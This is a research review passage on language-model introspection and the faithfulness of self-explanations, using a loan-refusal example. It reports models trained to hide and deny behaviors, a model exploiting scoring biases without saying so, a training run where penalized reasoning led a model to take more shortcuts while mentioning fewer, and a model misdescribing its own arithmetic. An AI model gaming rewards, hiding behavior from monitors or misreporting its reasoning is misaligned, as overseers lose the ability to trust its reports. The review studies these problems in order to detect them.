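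*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objected to their using the similarity between subjects' reports and outsiders' guesses as evidence that subjects lack access. When reports and guesses are both right, as they were for intelligence, they will match whether or not the subjects had access to their own reasons. A reanalysis of the job-applicant data also found evidence of access. But a comparison with outsiders is still needed, because accuracy alone can't distinguish someone who observes their own reasons from someone who guesses them well.

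A language model has privileged access when it has information about its own processing that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) contrasts this with general inference from public evidence. Mayne and colleagues made a comparison of this kind by swapping one model's explanations for another's, and found that the model's own explanations had only a small advantage.

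### Predicting oneself

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained the outsider to predict the model in question, so that it had a good chance of doing well. They asked about answers the model had not yet given. For example, they asked for the second character of the model's continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the correct answer was "u". They also asked whether the response would be an even number, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, and the researchers checked the answers by running the predicted model on the original text.

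The models did poorly at first, so the researchers trained each one on 30,000 examples of its own behavior. They trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior, then tested both on tasks that weren't in the training data. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap either, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama barely improved after 10,000 examples.

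The models might simply have memorized facts about themselves. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behavior and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed the model's behavior, but the new training included no questions about that behavior. Its predictions still matched its new behavior (35.4%) more often than its old behavior (21.7%).

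They suggest that a model answers these questions by simulation, internally working out the response it would give and then picking out the second character. This would explain why the models failed when the response was long, for instance when they had to predict the length of a response or the name of the main character in a story they would write.

Access of this kind gives a model its output but not the reason for it, and anyone can get the output by running the model, as Binder and colleagues point out. One of their tests came closer to reasons by asking whether the model would change its answer if the user replied, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, was correct 76.5% of the time. Llama's advantage in predicting itself therefore disappeared for an influence that matters to users and that models almost never disclosed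 in Chua and Evans's tests.

### A near-identical outsider

GPT-4o may also predict Llama badly because the two models are very different, not because Llama has special information about itself. A fairer test would compare Llama with an outsider that is almost identical to it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in their initial random seed.

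Their first experiment was about grammar. Take two sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", and call them S₁ and S₂. A language model assigns a probability P to each sentence, so its direct preference is

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

The researchers also asked each model questions, such as which of two sentences was better English, and calculated a second preference from the probabilities of the two possible replies. If a model can consult its own grammatical knowledge when asked about it, its replies should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match those of a near-identical model.

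They found no such effect. Both methods usually identified the grammatical sentence, but the preferences they measured were only weakly correlated (at most 0.25), even within one model. A model's replies agreed better with the direct preferences of similar models than with those of dissimilar ones. Once the researchers accounted for similarity, a model's replies agreed no better with its own direct preferences than with another model's. A second experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result, even for random strings of words, where there is no right answer to make different models agree.

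The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Song and colleagues tested models without any training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues' models also did badly before such training. Binder and colleagues did not use a near-identical model as the outsider, so some of the gap they measured may come from how different their models were. Song and colleagues accept that larger commercial models might do better on the test Song and colleagues used.

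### A sleeper's thermometer

A model can also report an internal setting accurately by reading its own output. A language model's temperature controls how randomly it picks its words. Comşa and Shanahan (2025) had a model write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as introspection in a "lightweight" sense if the temperature had helped cause it.

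Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reject this definition. Suppose someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake up. You can correctly report a fever, and your temperature caused the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer too. Song and colleagues instead propose that introspection must provide information about internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

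In one study, researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or a sentence of no specified kind, at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's when given its prompt and sentence.

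This illustrates well how a report can follow surface cues, but it is weak evidence about access in general. The judgments were no better than chance in any condition, so there was no accuracy to explain. Temperature is also an unusual setting, because it takes effect after the network has calculated its scores for the next word. It affects the network only through the sampled text, which an outsider can also read. A better test would be to ask the model about something that the network itself represents.

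### Planted preferences

Reports about reasons are harder to test, because the true reasons are usually unknown and often easy to guess. Nisbett and Wilson noticed this in studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, who could describe with at least some accuracy how much weight they gave each indicator. Their training had taught them which indicators ought to matter, so they could probably have stated the weights before seeing any cases. Nisbett and Wilson wanted researchers to discount any accuracy that such general rules could explain.

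Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, instead gave models preferences that nobody could guess. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, use the same design and give the example of Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. The researchers draw a random weight for each of five attributes, such as noise and price. Each machine then gets the score

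Σᵢ wᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of attribute i, xᵢ is the machine's value on it, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its range. The model sees many pairs of machines and learns to choose the one with the higher score, but the training text never states the weights. In a separate session, the researchers ask the model how much weight Samsa gives to each attribute. They compare the reply with the weights that best account for the model's actual choices.

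Plunkett and colleagues tested two models and found correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 between the weights the models reported and the weights they actually used. After the models were trained on accurate reports about some preferences, the correlations for preferences left out of the training were 0.74 and 0.75. The share of variation in the actual weights that the reports accounted for rose from a little under 30% to about 55%. The researchers also tested choices for which they had planted no preferences, so the models used their own weights. The training raised those correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

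Common sense can't explain the accuracy for the planted weights, since nothing about a washing machine reveals how much Samsa cares about noise. The results for the models' own weights are less secure. Most people prefer a quiet machine to a loud one, and a model's choices and reports may both reflect that common preference without the reports depending on the choices. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that this happened in their own study, where all but the smallest of the untrained models gave better-than-chance reports.

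An outsider can also recover the planted weights, which is how the researchers obtained the weights they used for comparison, but this requires enough of the model's choices, while the model needs only the question. This difference matters under Song and colleagues' definition, which doesn't allow the outsider to use more computation than the model does. Plunkett and colleagues caution that the reports may come from stored knowledge about the preferences rather than from observing a decision as it happens.

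A model can also act on a preference long before it can report it. Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen 3 32B on the choices of 100 characters and saved versions along the way. In an early version, the model's choices followed the planted weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). In a later version, the choices followed the weights somewhat more closely (0.92), while the correlation between reports and choices had risen to 0.83, even though the researchers never trained the model to make reports.

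Atkinson and colleagues then looked for the difference inside the network, which processes text in a sequence of layers. They removed the effects of training from one group of layers after another and found that the later version stored the preferences five or six layers earlier. In a smaller model with 40 layers, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 made the reports much more accurate than training all of them. They think the information has to be present early enough for the rest of the network to put it into words.

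Finally, they measured how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. In models with accurate reports, layer 38 contributed most to both tasks. In models with inaccurate reports, layer 38 contributed most to reporting and layer 49 to choosing. The similarity between the two tasks' patterns of contributions, where 1 means the same pattern, averaged 0.34 across 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 across 32 with inaccurate reports. This is fairly direct evidence that an accurate report can use the same information as the decision it describes. However, the overlap is only partial, and the models had learned simple numerical preferences that suit this kind of report unusually well.

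### How a model adds 36 and 59

Tracing a model's computation can also expose a false report. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of steps combined rough values to get about 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

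This explanation is wrong about what happened in the network, though a reader could not tell that from the question or the answer. It would still do well in a prediction test, because anyone who believes it will expect correct sums, and the model will usually provide them. It would do equally well if another model had written it, since the school method is the standard account of how to add and appears in many texts. Nisbett and Wilson similarly described people's reports as explanations that a culture supplies.

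The case shows that a model can perform a calculation without being able to describe it. It covers only one calculation, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Labels that the words give away

Other studies have reported that models can describe their internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reexamined several of them. In one, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations, the numbers a network calculates internally, while it processed short statements such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". They sorted the statements into two groups according to these numbers. Then they showed the model some statements with their group labels and had it label new ones. Because the labels came from the model's activations, labeling new statements correctly seemed to require access to those activations.

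In one version of the experiment, the labels came from a measurement of the model's activations that separated unethical from ordinary behavior, a difference readers can see in the words. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment after shuffling the ethical labels used to build the measurement. The new labels still came from the activations but no longer corresponded to anything in the meaning of the statements, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. In another version, where the labels came from the main patterns of variation in the activations, a simple classifier that saw only the initial representations of the input words did at least as well as the model.

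They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), which measured how strongly a model held a fact from training against a false claim in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict which of three levels its own measurement fell into. The table compares its accuracy with that of a classifier that saw only the two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome".

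| Model | Strength of which belief | Model's own accuracy | Classifier that saw two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | The fact from training | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | The false claim | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | The fact from training | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | The false claim | 42% | 50% |

The classifier has the same role as the outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's study, and its success has the same limits as evidence. It shows that the models could have worked from the names alone but doesn't prove that they did. The models' accuracy is therefore no evidence that they used their activations in any special way.

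### Inserted concepts

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing the model's activations but not the text. Researchers can find a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept and add it while the model is running. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its "mind" and would do so in only some trials. The model then had to report whether it detected an injected thought, which an outsider could not determine from the prompt.

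When a concept was inserted into Claude models, they sometimes reported that something unusual had happened and occasionally named the concept. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found that the production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. The models' reports depend on something inside the model that the text doesn't reveal, and Singh and colleagues agree that the design meets the condition of privileged access.

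Singh and colleagues dispute what the models detected. In Lindsey's experiment, every insertion also made the model's state unusual, so a model that reacted to anything odd would score just as well. They added trials with normal activations but a strange prompt that described the model as obsessed with some concept and relating everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's original result, and Llama detected insertions considerably more often than Claude had. But both also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt was strange.

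This mistake is understandable, because a model with only two possible replies has no good way to report a strange prompt. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third reply for altered prompts. Llama still performed near chance and mostly reported altered activations, while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had largely succeeded in the original version, also failed this one. They could not test the Claude model that Lindsey used, because nobody outside Anthropic has access to it. They conclude that success in the original experiment is not enough to show that a model monitors its activations, but they leave open whether these models can do so.

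Even a correct detection may contain very little information. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models can detect that a concept was inserted even when they cannot identify it. The report "Something affected my decision" would be accurate but useless to a refused applicant, who needs to know what the influence was.

Ferrara tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and found no sign that they could detect interventions. Their reports scored 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But simple classifiers that read the activations of two of the models detected an intervention 95.8% and 75.0% of the time, and a model trained for the task was almost perfect. Another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave the same yes-or-no reply every time, but its stated confidence differed enough between trials to score 0.647. Singh and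 colleagues got their positive results from larger models and chose the settings at which each model detected insertions best, which may be why the two studies' results on simple detection differ.

Success can also depend on how conspicuous the insertion is. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) had OLMo 3 32B read nine numbered sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked which one. When they made a change at layer 0 that was four times as large as a typical activation, the finished base model picked the right sentence 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. With a change of the same relative size at layer 6, accuracy was 37.7%.

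Rubin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. It was right 98.3% of the time at an early stage of the model's training, when the model itself was still guessing. Even in a network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time. A large insertion is therefore easy to detect, and a model that learns to report it may have no wider ability to inspect its own computation. Rubin and colleagues cite Macar and colleagues (2026), who found that detection depends on the layer and the conditions of the intervention. Macar and colleagues also found that yes-or-no detection emerged during preference optimization, a late stage of training that uses comparisons between answers.

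### Accuracy, access and monitoring

Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection in the strong sense. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceed some threshold. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on internal states that no reader of the text can see, but the program would not represent those states as its own. Singh and colleagues reserve the strong sense for a system that represents something about its own representations, for example that it produced an answer by guessing. They want evidence about how the network is organized, because reports alone can't distinguish such a system from the threshold program.

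Three claims about a self-explanation are therefore easy to confuse, and each needs a different test:

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The explanation is accurate | Change the stated cause and record the output, plant a cause in advance, or trace the computation |
| It uses privileged access | Compare it with what the best outsider can infer from the inputs and outputs |
| It involves monitoring of internal states | Look inside the network for representations of its own representations |

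An explanation only has to be accurate to be faithful, wherever it came from. A counterfactual search, for example, runs outside the model and needs no privileged access, but it can still correctly find that an income of 40 would have brought approval. If the lender's language model refuses an applicant because of a low income and explains that the income was too low, the explanation is faithful even if the model inferred it from general knowledge of lending rather than by introspection.

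To be faithful, an explanation must be accurate about the cause of the answer, so the school method is unfaithful even though it predicts the right sum. Parcalabescu and Frank worried that a model's answers and explanations may come from separate processes, but an explanation produced separately can still be accurate.

Access matters because it affects how far we can expect accuracy to extend. The women in Nisbett and Bellows's study accurately reported what influenced their judgments of the applicant's intelligence, where the usual assumptions were correct, but did badly on what influenced how much they liked her, where those assumptions were wrong. A language model that works from general knowledge should fail in the same kind of case. If a foreign-sounding name led it to refuse a loan, it would probably cite income or debt, based on what it knows about lending. A model with access to the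 name's influence could in principle report it. Atkinson and colleagues have such cases in mind when they ask for reports that arise from the process they describe, because some claims are too hard to check against behavior.

Access doesn't guarantee an accurate report, however. Song and colleagues' definition allows introspection to be unreliable, as long as outsiders with the same resources are even less reliable. A report can also be accurate without depending on the state it describes. Rubin and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues in which models accurately reported an internal signal by relying on other information correlated with it. Such reports will be inaccurate when the correlation no longer holds.

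An auditor can therefore test the lender's explanations without first determining whether the model introspects. The most useful test cases are refusals that an outsider would explain wrongly, such as the model refusing someone with a good income and little debt because of their name.

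## Training models to explain themselves

A developer can train a model with the same tests used to check its explanations. The lender's developer, for example, could reward the model each time its explanation passes. However, nobody can write the correct explanations in advance, because whether "Your income was too low" is faithful depends on how this particular model decides, and training may change that. Researchers therefore derive the training signal from the model's own behavior or internal activity.

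### Rewarding accurate mentions

Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B to explain their answers. They inserted something into a question and recorded whether it changed the model's answer. In a new session, the model saw the altered question with its answer and wrote an explanation. The explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. The model wrote 16 explanations per question, and training made the better-rewarded ones more likely.

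Some insertions were single adverbs or adjectives, such as "smilingly". Others were opinions in favor of a wrong answer, such as a remark that the user's teacher believed the answer was C. Each model was trained on only one kind. The researchers balanced the data so that the insertion had changed the answer in half of the cases. A model that always or never mentions the insertion therefore earns only half of the possible reward.

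The table shows the correlation between influence and mention on test questions like those used in training and on two new tasks, one about common sense and one about general knowledge.

| Model | Insertion | Familiar tasks, before | Familiar tasks, after | New tasks, before | New tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen | Opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |
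| Llama | Random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen | Random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |

The training clearly worked on familiar tasks. The score of 0.691 on new tasks is impressive, but it comes from only one model and one kind of insertion. Llama kept much less of its gain on opinions, and both models scored close to zero on new tasks for random words.

The training carried over even less from one kind of insertion to the other. After training on opinions, Llama's score on random words rose from 0.048 to 0.178, while Qwen's barely changed (0.210 to 0.208). After training on random words, Llama scored 0.057 on opinions and Qwen 0.069, both within the margin of error of their starting points. Cheah and colleagues describe the 0.178 in their text as transfer from random words to opinions, and they suggest that Llama had partly learned an abstract rule linking influence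 to disclosure. But their results table lists that figure as transfer from opinions to random words, so the table offers little support for the suggestion.

### Detecting an influence without stating it

Cheah and colleagues also tried supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. They asked the models whether an insertion had changed their decision and trained them on the correct yes-or-no answer. For Qwen, the correlation between its replies and the insertions' true influence rose from 0.239 to 0.552 for random words and from −0.049 to 0.592 for opinions.

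But when the researchers asked the newly trained models to explain their answers, the models mostly failed to mention the influences they had learned to detect. They often gave generic explanations, such as that the word did not affect the decision. A model that omits an influence from its explanation may therefore still have usable information about it. Training a model to use that information in one kind of reply may not change its other replies.

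The yes-or-no question is also much easier because it names the possible factor, as in "Did my name matter?" An applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" needs the model to bring up the name. Good performance on the easier question doesn't establish privileged access either, because the researchers did not train a second model on the same replies for comparison. Training on one-word replies may also have taught the models to stop writing early, which Cheah and colleagues say they neither confirmed nor ruled out.

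### Other ways to earn the reward

A model trained to earn a reward may do so in ways its designers didn't intend, and Cheah and colleagues looked for two of these. The first was writing less, which makes a model less likely to mention an irrelevant insertion by accident. The trained models did write shorter explanations, especially when they left the insertion out. The researchers interpret this as caution but acknowledge that shorter explanations can omit context that a human overseer needs.

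The second was copying large parts of the question, including the insertion. The researchers calculated the share of each explanation's words that came from the question, and found no significant increase when the model correctly mentioned an influential insertion.

Neither check tests whether a mention explains anything. In one published example, the question is what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions and cuts to the chase, will want to do next. The researchers inserted "tutorially" into the option about giving directions in an organized fashion, and the model switched from that option to the one about making sure the directions were accurate. After training, its explanation was that Remy would want to be concise, without worrying whether the directions were accurate or organized in a "tutorially" fashion. This explanation earned the full reward because it contains the inserted word,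 although it contradicts the model's answer and doesn't present the word as a reason for anything.

A further problem is that Cheah and colleagues made the records of influence only once, with the original model, and used them throughout training. Explanations and decisions can come to agree through changes in either, and the researchers accept that part of the gain may come from decisions drifting toward the old records. They did not measure this drift or its effect on the accuracy of the answers. A lender that trained its model this way would have to check whether the model still approved the same people.

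### Copying a feature-attribution method

Instead of rewarding explanations after the model writes them, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* builds explanations for the model to imitate. The researchers replaced each word of a text in turn with a redaction tag and calculated the word's influence as

I(w) = P(ŷ | x) − P(ŷ | x with w redacted),

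where ŷ is the model's answer to the full text x. From the most influential word they made three kinds of explanation: the word itself, the text with that word blanked out, and a counterfactual with a different word in its place. They trained two versions of Tulu 2, a chat model built on Llama 2, on 50,000 such explanations for each combination of task and format. Then they applied Madsen and colleagues' check, which edits the text as the explanation indicates and queries the model again.

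When the version with 13 billion parameters explained the sentiment of tweets, its pass rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for listed words, from 11.0% to 20.4% for blanked-out texts and from 30.3% to 59.5% for counterfactuals. Training on the correct sentiment labels instead did not produce a similar gain, so the improvement did not come from practice at the task. Results on other tasks were mixed. When the same model judged whether one sentence follows from another, the pass rate for its counterfactuals fell from 24.3% to 19.2%.

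On 1,000 tweets, only 30% to 44% of the targets themselves passed the check, depending on the model and the format. For listed words, this is probably close to the highest possible pass rate. With two possible answers, the word whose redaction lowers the probability most should flip the answer if any single word can, so for most tweets no one-word explanation would have passed. The method still outputs a word for these tweets, and a model trained on its output learns to do the same, when a more faithful explanation would be that no single word determined the answer.

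Redacting words one at a time also underrates words that convey the same sentiment, such as "awful" and "hate" in the same tweet, so a third word may rank highest. A model that imitates the targets perfectly will repeat this mistake. It could do better only where the targets can be improved on, as with counterfactuals, where the replacement word was only the model's suggestion. The trained model's counterfactuals passed more often than the targets (59.5%, compared with 43.5%), although the two figures come from different tweets.

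Training a model to explain its answers about tweets by listing words also raised the pass rate for listed words on two other tasks, by 7.2 and 4.4 percentage points. Training in the other two formats carried over poorly to new tasks. Training in one format improved explanations in the others, which the researchers find notable because listing words and rewriting a sentence look so different. However, they built the targets for all three formats from the same influential word, so a model that had learned to find that word could use it in any of them.

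The researchers also checked whether the model had memorized a fixed list of words. It probably had not, because its successful explanations used words like "hate" and "sad" for tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" for news topics. However, anyone asked for the important words would choose similar ones, so this is weak evidence that the model had learned about itself.

### A trained copy that explains the original

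Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained a copy of a model to explain the original, which they left unchanged. This isn't strictly self-explanation, because training changes the copy. But it avoids the drift in Cheah and colleagues' method, so a lender could keep making decisions with a model it had already tested.

One of their tasks resembles the tests with planted hints. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, and the copy had to predict whether the original's answer would change without the hint, and to what. They got the correct replies by running the original on both versions, so the targets were recorded outputs rather than estimates of importance. In a second task, they replaced some of the original's internal activity with activity from a different sentence, and the explainer predicted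 the effect on the output. The table shows how often the explainers were completely right about Qwen 3 8B.

| Explainer | Removing a hint | Replacing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The untrained model predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change the answer, although the answer changed in about half of them. Training therefore made a large difference, and so did using a copy of the model in question to make the predictions.

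Li and colleagues take the second difference as evidence of privileged access, but their third task suggests that a close relative may do as well as the model itself. In that task, the explainers described in words what kind of text activates a given pattern inside Llama 3.1 8B, and a language model scored the descriptions against existing labels. The copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, slightly below the 77.0 of its predecessor, Llama 3 8B. A much larger Llama scored at most 74.1, and Qwen scored 70.3. Li and colleagues found that explainers did better the more their internal activity resembled the target's. Song and colleagues likewise found that a close relative can do as well as the model itself when the task is judging grammar. The hint experiment doesn't show how well a close relative would have done, because the only outsider was a model from a different family.

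The copy's advantage is useful even if it isn't exclusive, because the copy needs less training data. With 0.8% of the training examples, the copy's descriptions reached 71% of their final score, while Qwen's reached 35%.

The target labels in the third task came from an automated method, and their flaws affected the scores. A person reviewed 100 of the trained model's descriptions that had scored zero. The label was poor in about 44% of these cases, the scoring model had made a mistake in 11%, and the trained model had clearly made an error in only about 27%. For example, one pattern responds to phrases like "rather than". The label described it as technical terms about computation, while the trained model correctly described it as phrases that express contrast. A model can therefore lose points when its description is more accurate than the label. The hint task largely avoids this problem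 because a second query shows what the original model does without the hint.

Li and colleagues also suggest the reverse, training a model to behave as its explanations describe. If an explanation from the lender's model is that names don't matter, the developer could train the model until names no longer affect its decisions. The explanation would become faithful because the decisions had improved. Li and colleagues still want more rigorous tests to back up such explanations when the stakes are high.

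### Describing habits instead of decisions

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report their general habits. They made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and trained each to behave in a known way, such as always choosing the cheapest home or introducing errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained one small set of additional weights, called an adapter, that makes any of these copies describe its own habit when asked. A final round of training favored accurate reports over invented ones.

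The main test used AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviors that their makers had trained them to deny. An AI agent investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. With the adapter, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best method that examines a model's internal activity. Shenoy and colleagues also applied the adapter to a model that others had trained to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its answers. The model reported 16 of them, compared with two without the adapter, but never mentioned that it exploited them to get high scores.

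Training on more kinds of habit helped mostly with new habits of familiar kinds. In tests on Qwen 3 14B, increasing the number of kinds from one to seven raised the rate of correct reports on these habits from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five kinds and then levelled off.

False reports are common. The adapter produced claims of hidden abilities in 33.0% of replies about two models that did hide their abilities, but also in 15.8% of replies about comparable models that did not. When a model lacks the habits the adapter was trained on, the adapter tends to falsely report habits like those in its training data.

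A report like "I tend to refuse people with foreign-sounding names" wouldn't tell our applicant why the lender refused this application, but an auditor could test it by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the name. If the report were false, the auditor would have wasted a few queries. Without any report, the auditor might never think of testing names. This use doesn't require introspection in the strict sense, which Shenoy and colleagues don't claim the adapter produces.

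### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can also make a model's account of itself worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, with a penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

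Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures showing that, over the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. Someone who monitored only the wording would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 at the start there were about 1,260 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 112 to about 460.

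In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

This evidence concerns reasoning written before an answer, while Cheah and colleagues trained explanations written afterward. Google also penalized admissions of a shortcut whether or not they were true, whereas Cheah and colleagues rewarded a mention only if it was accurate. But developers could easily repeat Google's mistake with explanations. Suppose customers complain whenever the lender's model mentions their name as a factor, and the developer trains the model to avoid complaints. The model will stop mentioning the name, but the name may still affect its decisions.

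Rewarding informative reasoning may have the opposite effect. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward reasoning according to how much it reveals about the model's own output, which requires no labels or monitor. They tested this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example through training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. But informative reasoning can still be unfaithful. "I will refuse this loan because of the debt" fully reveals the output, even if the debt did not influence the decision.

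### Judging a model by the measure it trained on

If a model still does badly on a measure after being trained on it, its explanations are clearly unfaithful by that standard. A good score is harder to interpret. Cheah and colleagues built the opinions they inserted from a short list of templates about people such as teachers, friends and family. A model could learn to look for these sentences and estimate whether they had changed its answer, without getting any better at noticing other influences. Testing it on new tasks wouldn't reveal this, because the inserted sentences would still look the same.

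Testing a trained model on a different kind of influence shows whether its explanations have improved more generally. Qwen is the clearest case. After training on opinions, it scored 0.607 for opinions on familiar tasks and 0.691 on new ones, but it was no better than before for random words. The random-word result is more relevant to whether a model's explanation would mention the influence of an applicant's foreign-sounding name, since names weren't in the training data either. Plunkett and colleagues' training improved reports about preferences it had not covered, but these were still numerical weights on product attributes, the same kind of preference as in the training.

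The balanced data also make the scores look better than they would in use. A correlation of 0.664 could mean that the model mentions 83% of influential opinions and 17% of the others. Suppose opinions appear in 1,000 applications but change only 20 decisions. The model would mention about 17 of the 20 influential opinions and about 165 that made no difference, so only about one mention in eleven would be right.

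A developer can prepare for these problems by deciding before training starts to reserve whole kinds of influence for testing. It could train the lender's model on opinions and stray words, for instance, then test it on names, writing style and the order of the documents. It could also use a different kind of test, such as whether readers of the explanations predict the model's decisions on new applications better after the training than before. In both cases, the developer must not use the results to choose between training runs, because it would then pick the model that happened to do best on the test.

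## Explanations from deployed services

A developer can set aside names for testing because it controls the model and its training. A refused applicant usually has only the lender's decision and explanation. The lender may have reasons to leave something out of the explanation, for example to keep its methods from competitors or to hide that it illegally considered the applicant's nationality.

### What one explanation can show

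Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare such a service to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin color. Because this is illegal, he hides it and might blame someone's white shoes instead. That person can check that their shoes are white and that the bouncer refused them, but not whether he refuses everybody in white shoes.

Our applicant, with an income of 35, is in the same position after reading "Your income was below 40." The statement is true, and it is a sensible reason for a refusal. Whether it was the lender's reason depends on how the lender treats other people, which the applicant can't see. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that the applicant can never determine this from a single explanation, even if the service always provides one that fits the decision. Many rules, including legitimate ones, would produce the same decision about one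 person.

The theorem also covers explanations that would be faithful by construction if the lender built them honestly, because the applicant has to trust that it did. An applicant could check a counterfactual by applying again with the changed facts, but that takes a second query. The theorem shows only that an honest service and a dishonest one can look the same to a customer with one explanation, not that services lie.

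### Pairs that differ in one fact

An outsider with more than one query can submit two applications that differ only in the suspect fact. Le Merrer and Trédan call the two applications an incoherent pair if the decisions differ. If a service always gives the same output for the same input, one such pair proves that the suspect fact can affect its decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan also prove that every service that uses the suspect facts has at least one incoherent pair. Trying every possible input would therefore always expose such a service, but this is infeasible for most models.

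The test uses only the decisions, so it works whatever the lender writes in its explanations. An incoherent pair, like a planted cue, can show that an explanation left something out.

To find out how often such pairs occur, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks to classify people as good or bad credit risks, using data on 1,000 real clients of a German bank. For each of 50 clients, they substituted the suspect features of each of the other 49, which gave 2,450 altered profiles per network. They then counted how often the network's decision changed.

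If a fraction p of pairs are incoherent, the chance that n independent pairs all miss the problem is (1 − p)ⁿ. For this chance to be at most 1%, the auditor needs

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

pairs, rounded up. The table applies the formula to the average rates.

| Feature replaced | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Sex/status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
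| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four together | 4.25% | 107 |

Le Merrer and Trédan report larger numbers, from 160 to 2,555. These match a confidence level of 99.9% rather than the 99% they state, and the figures for employment and age are swapped.

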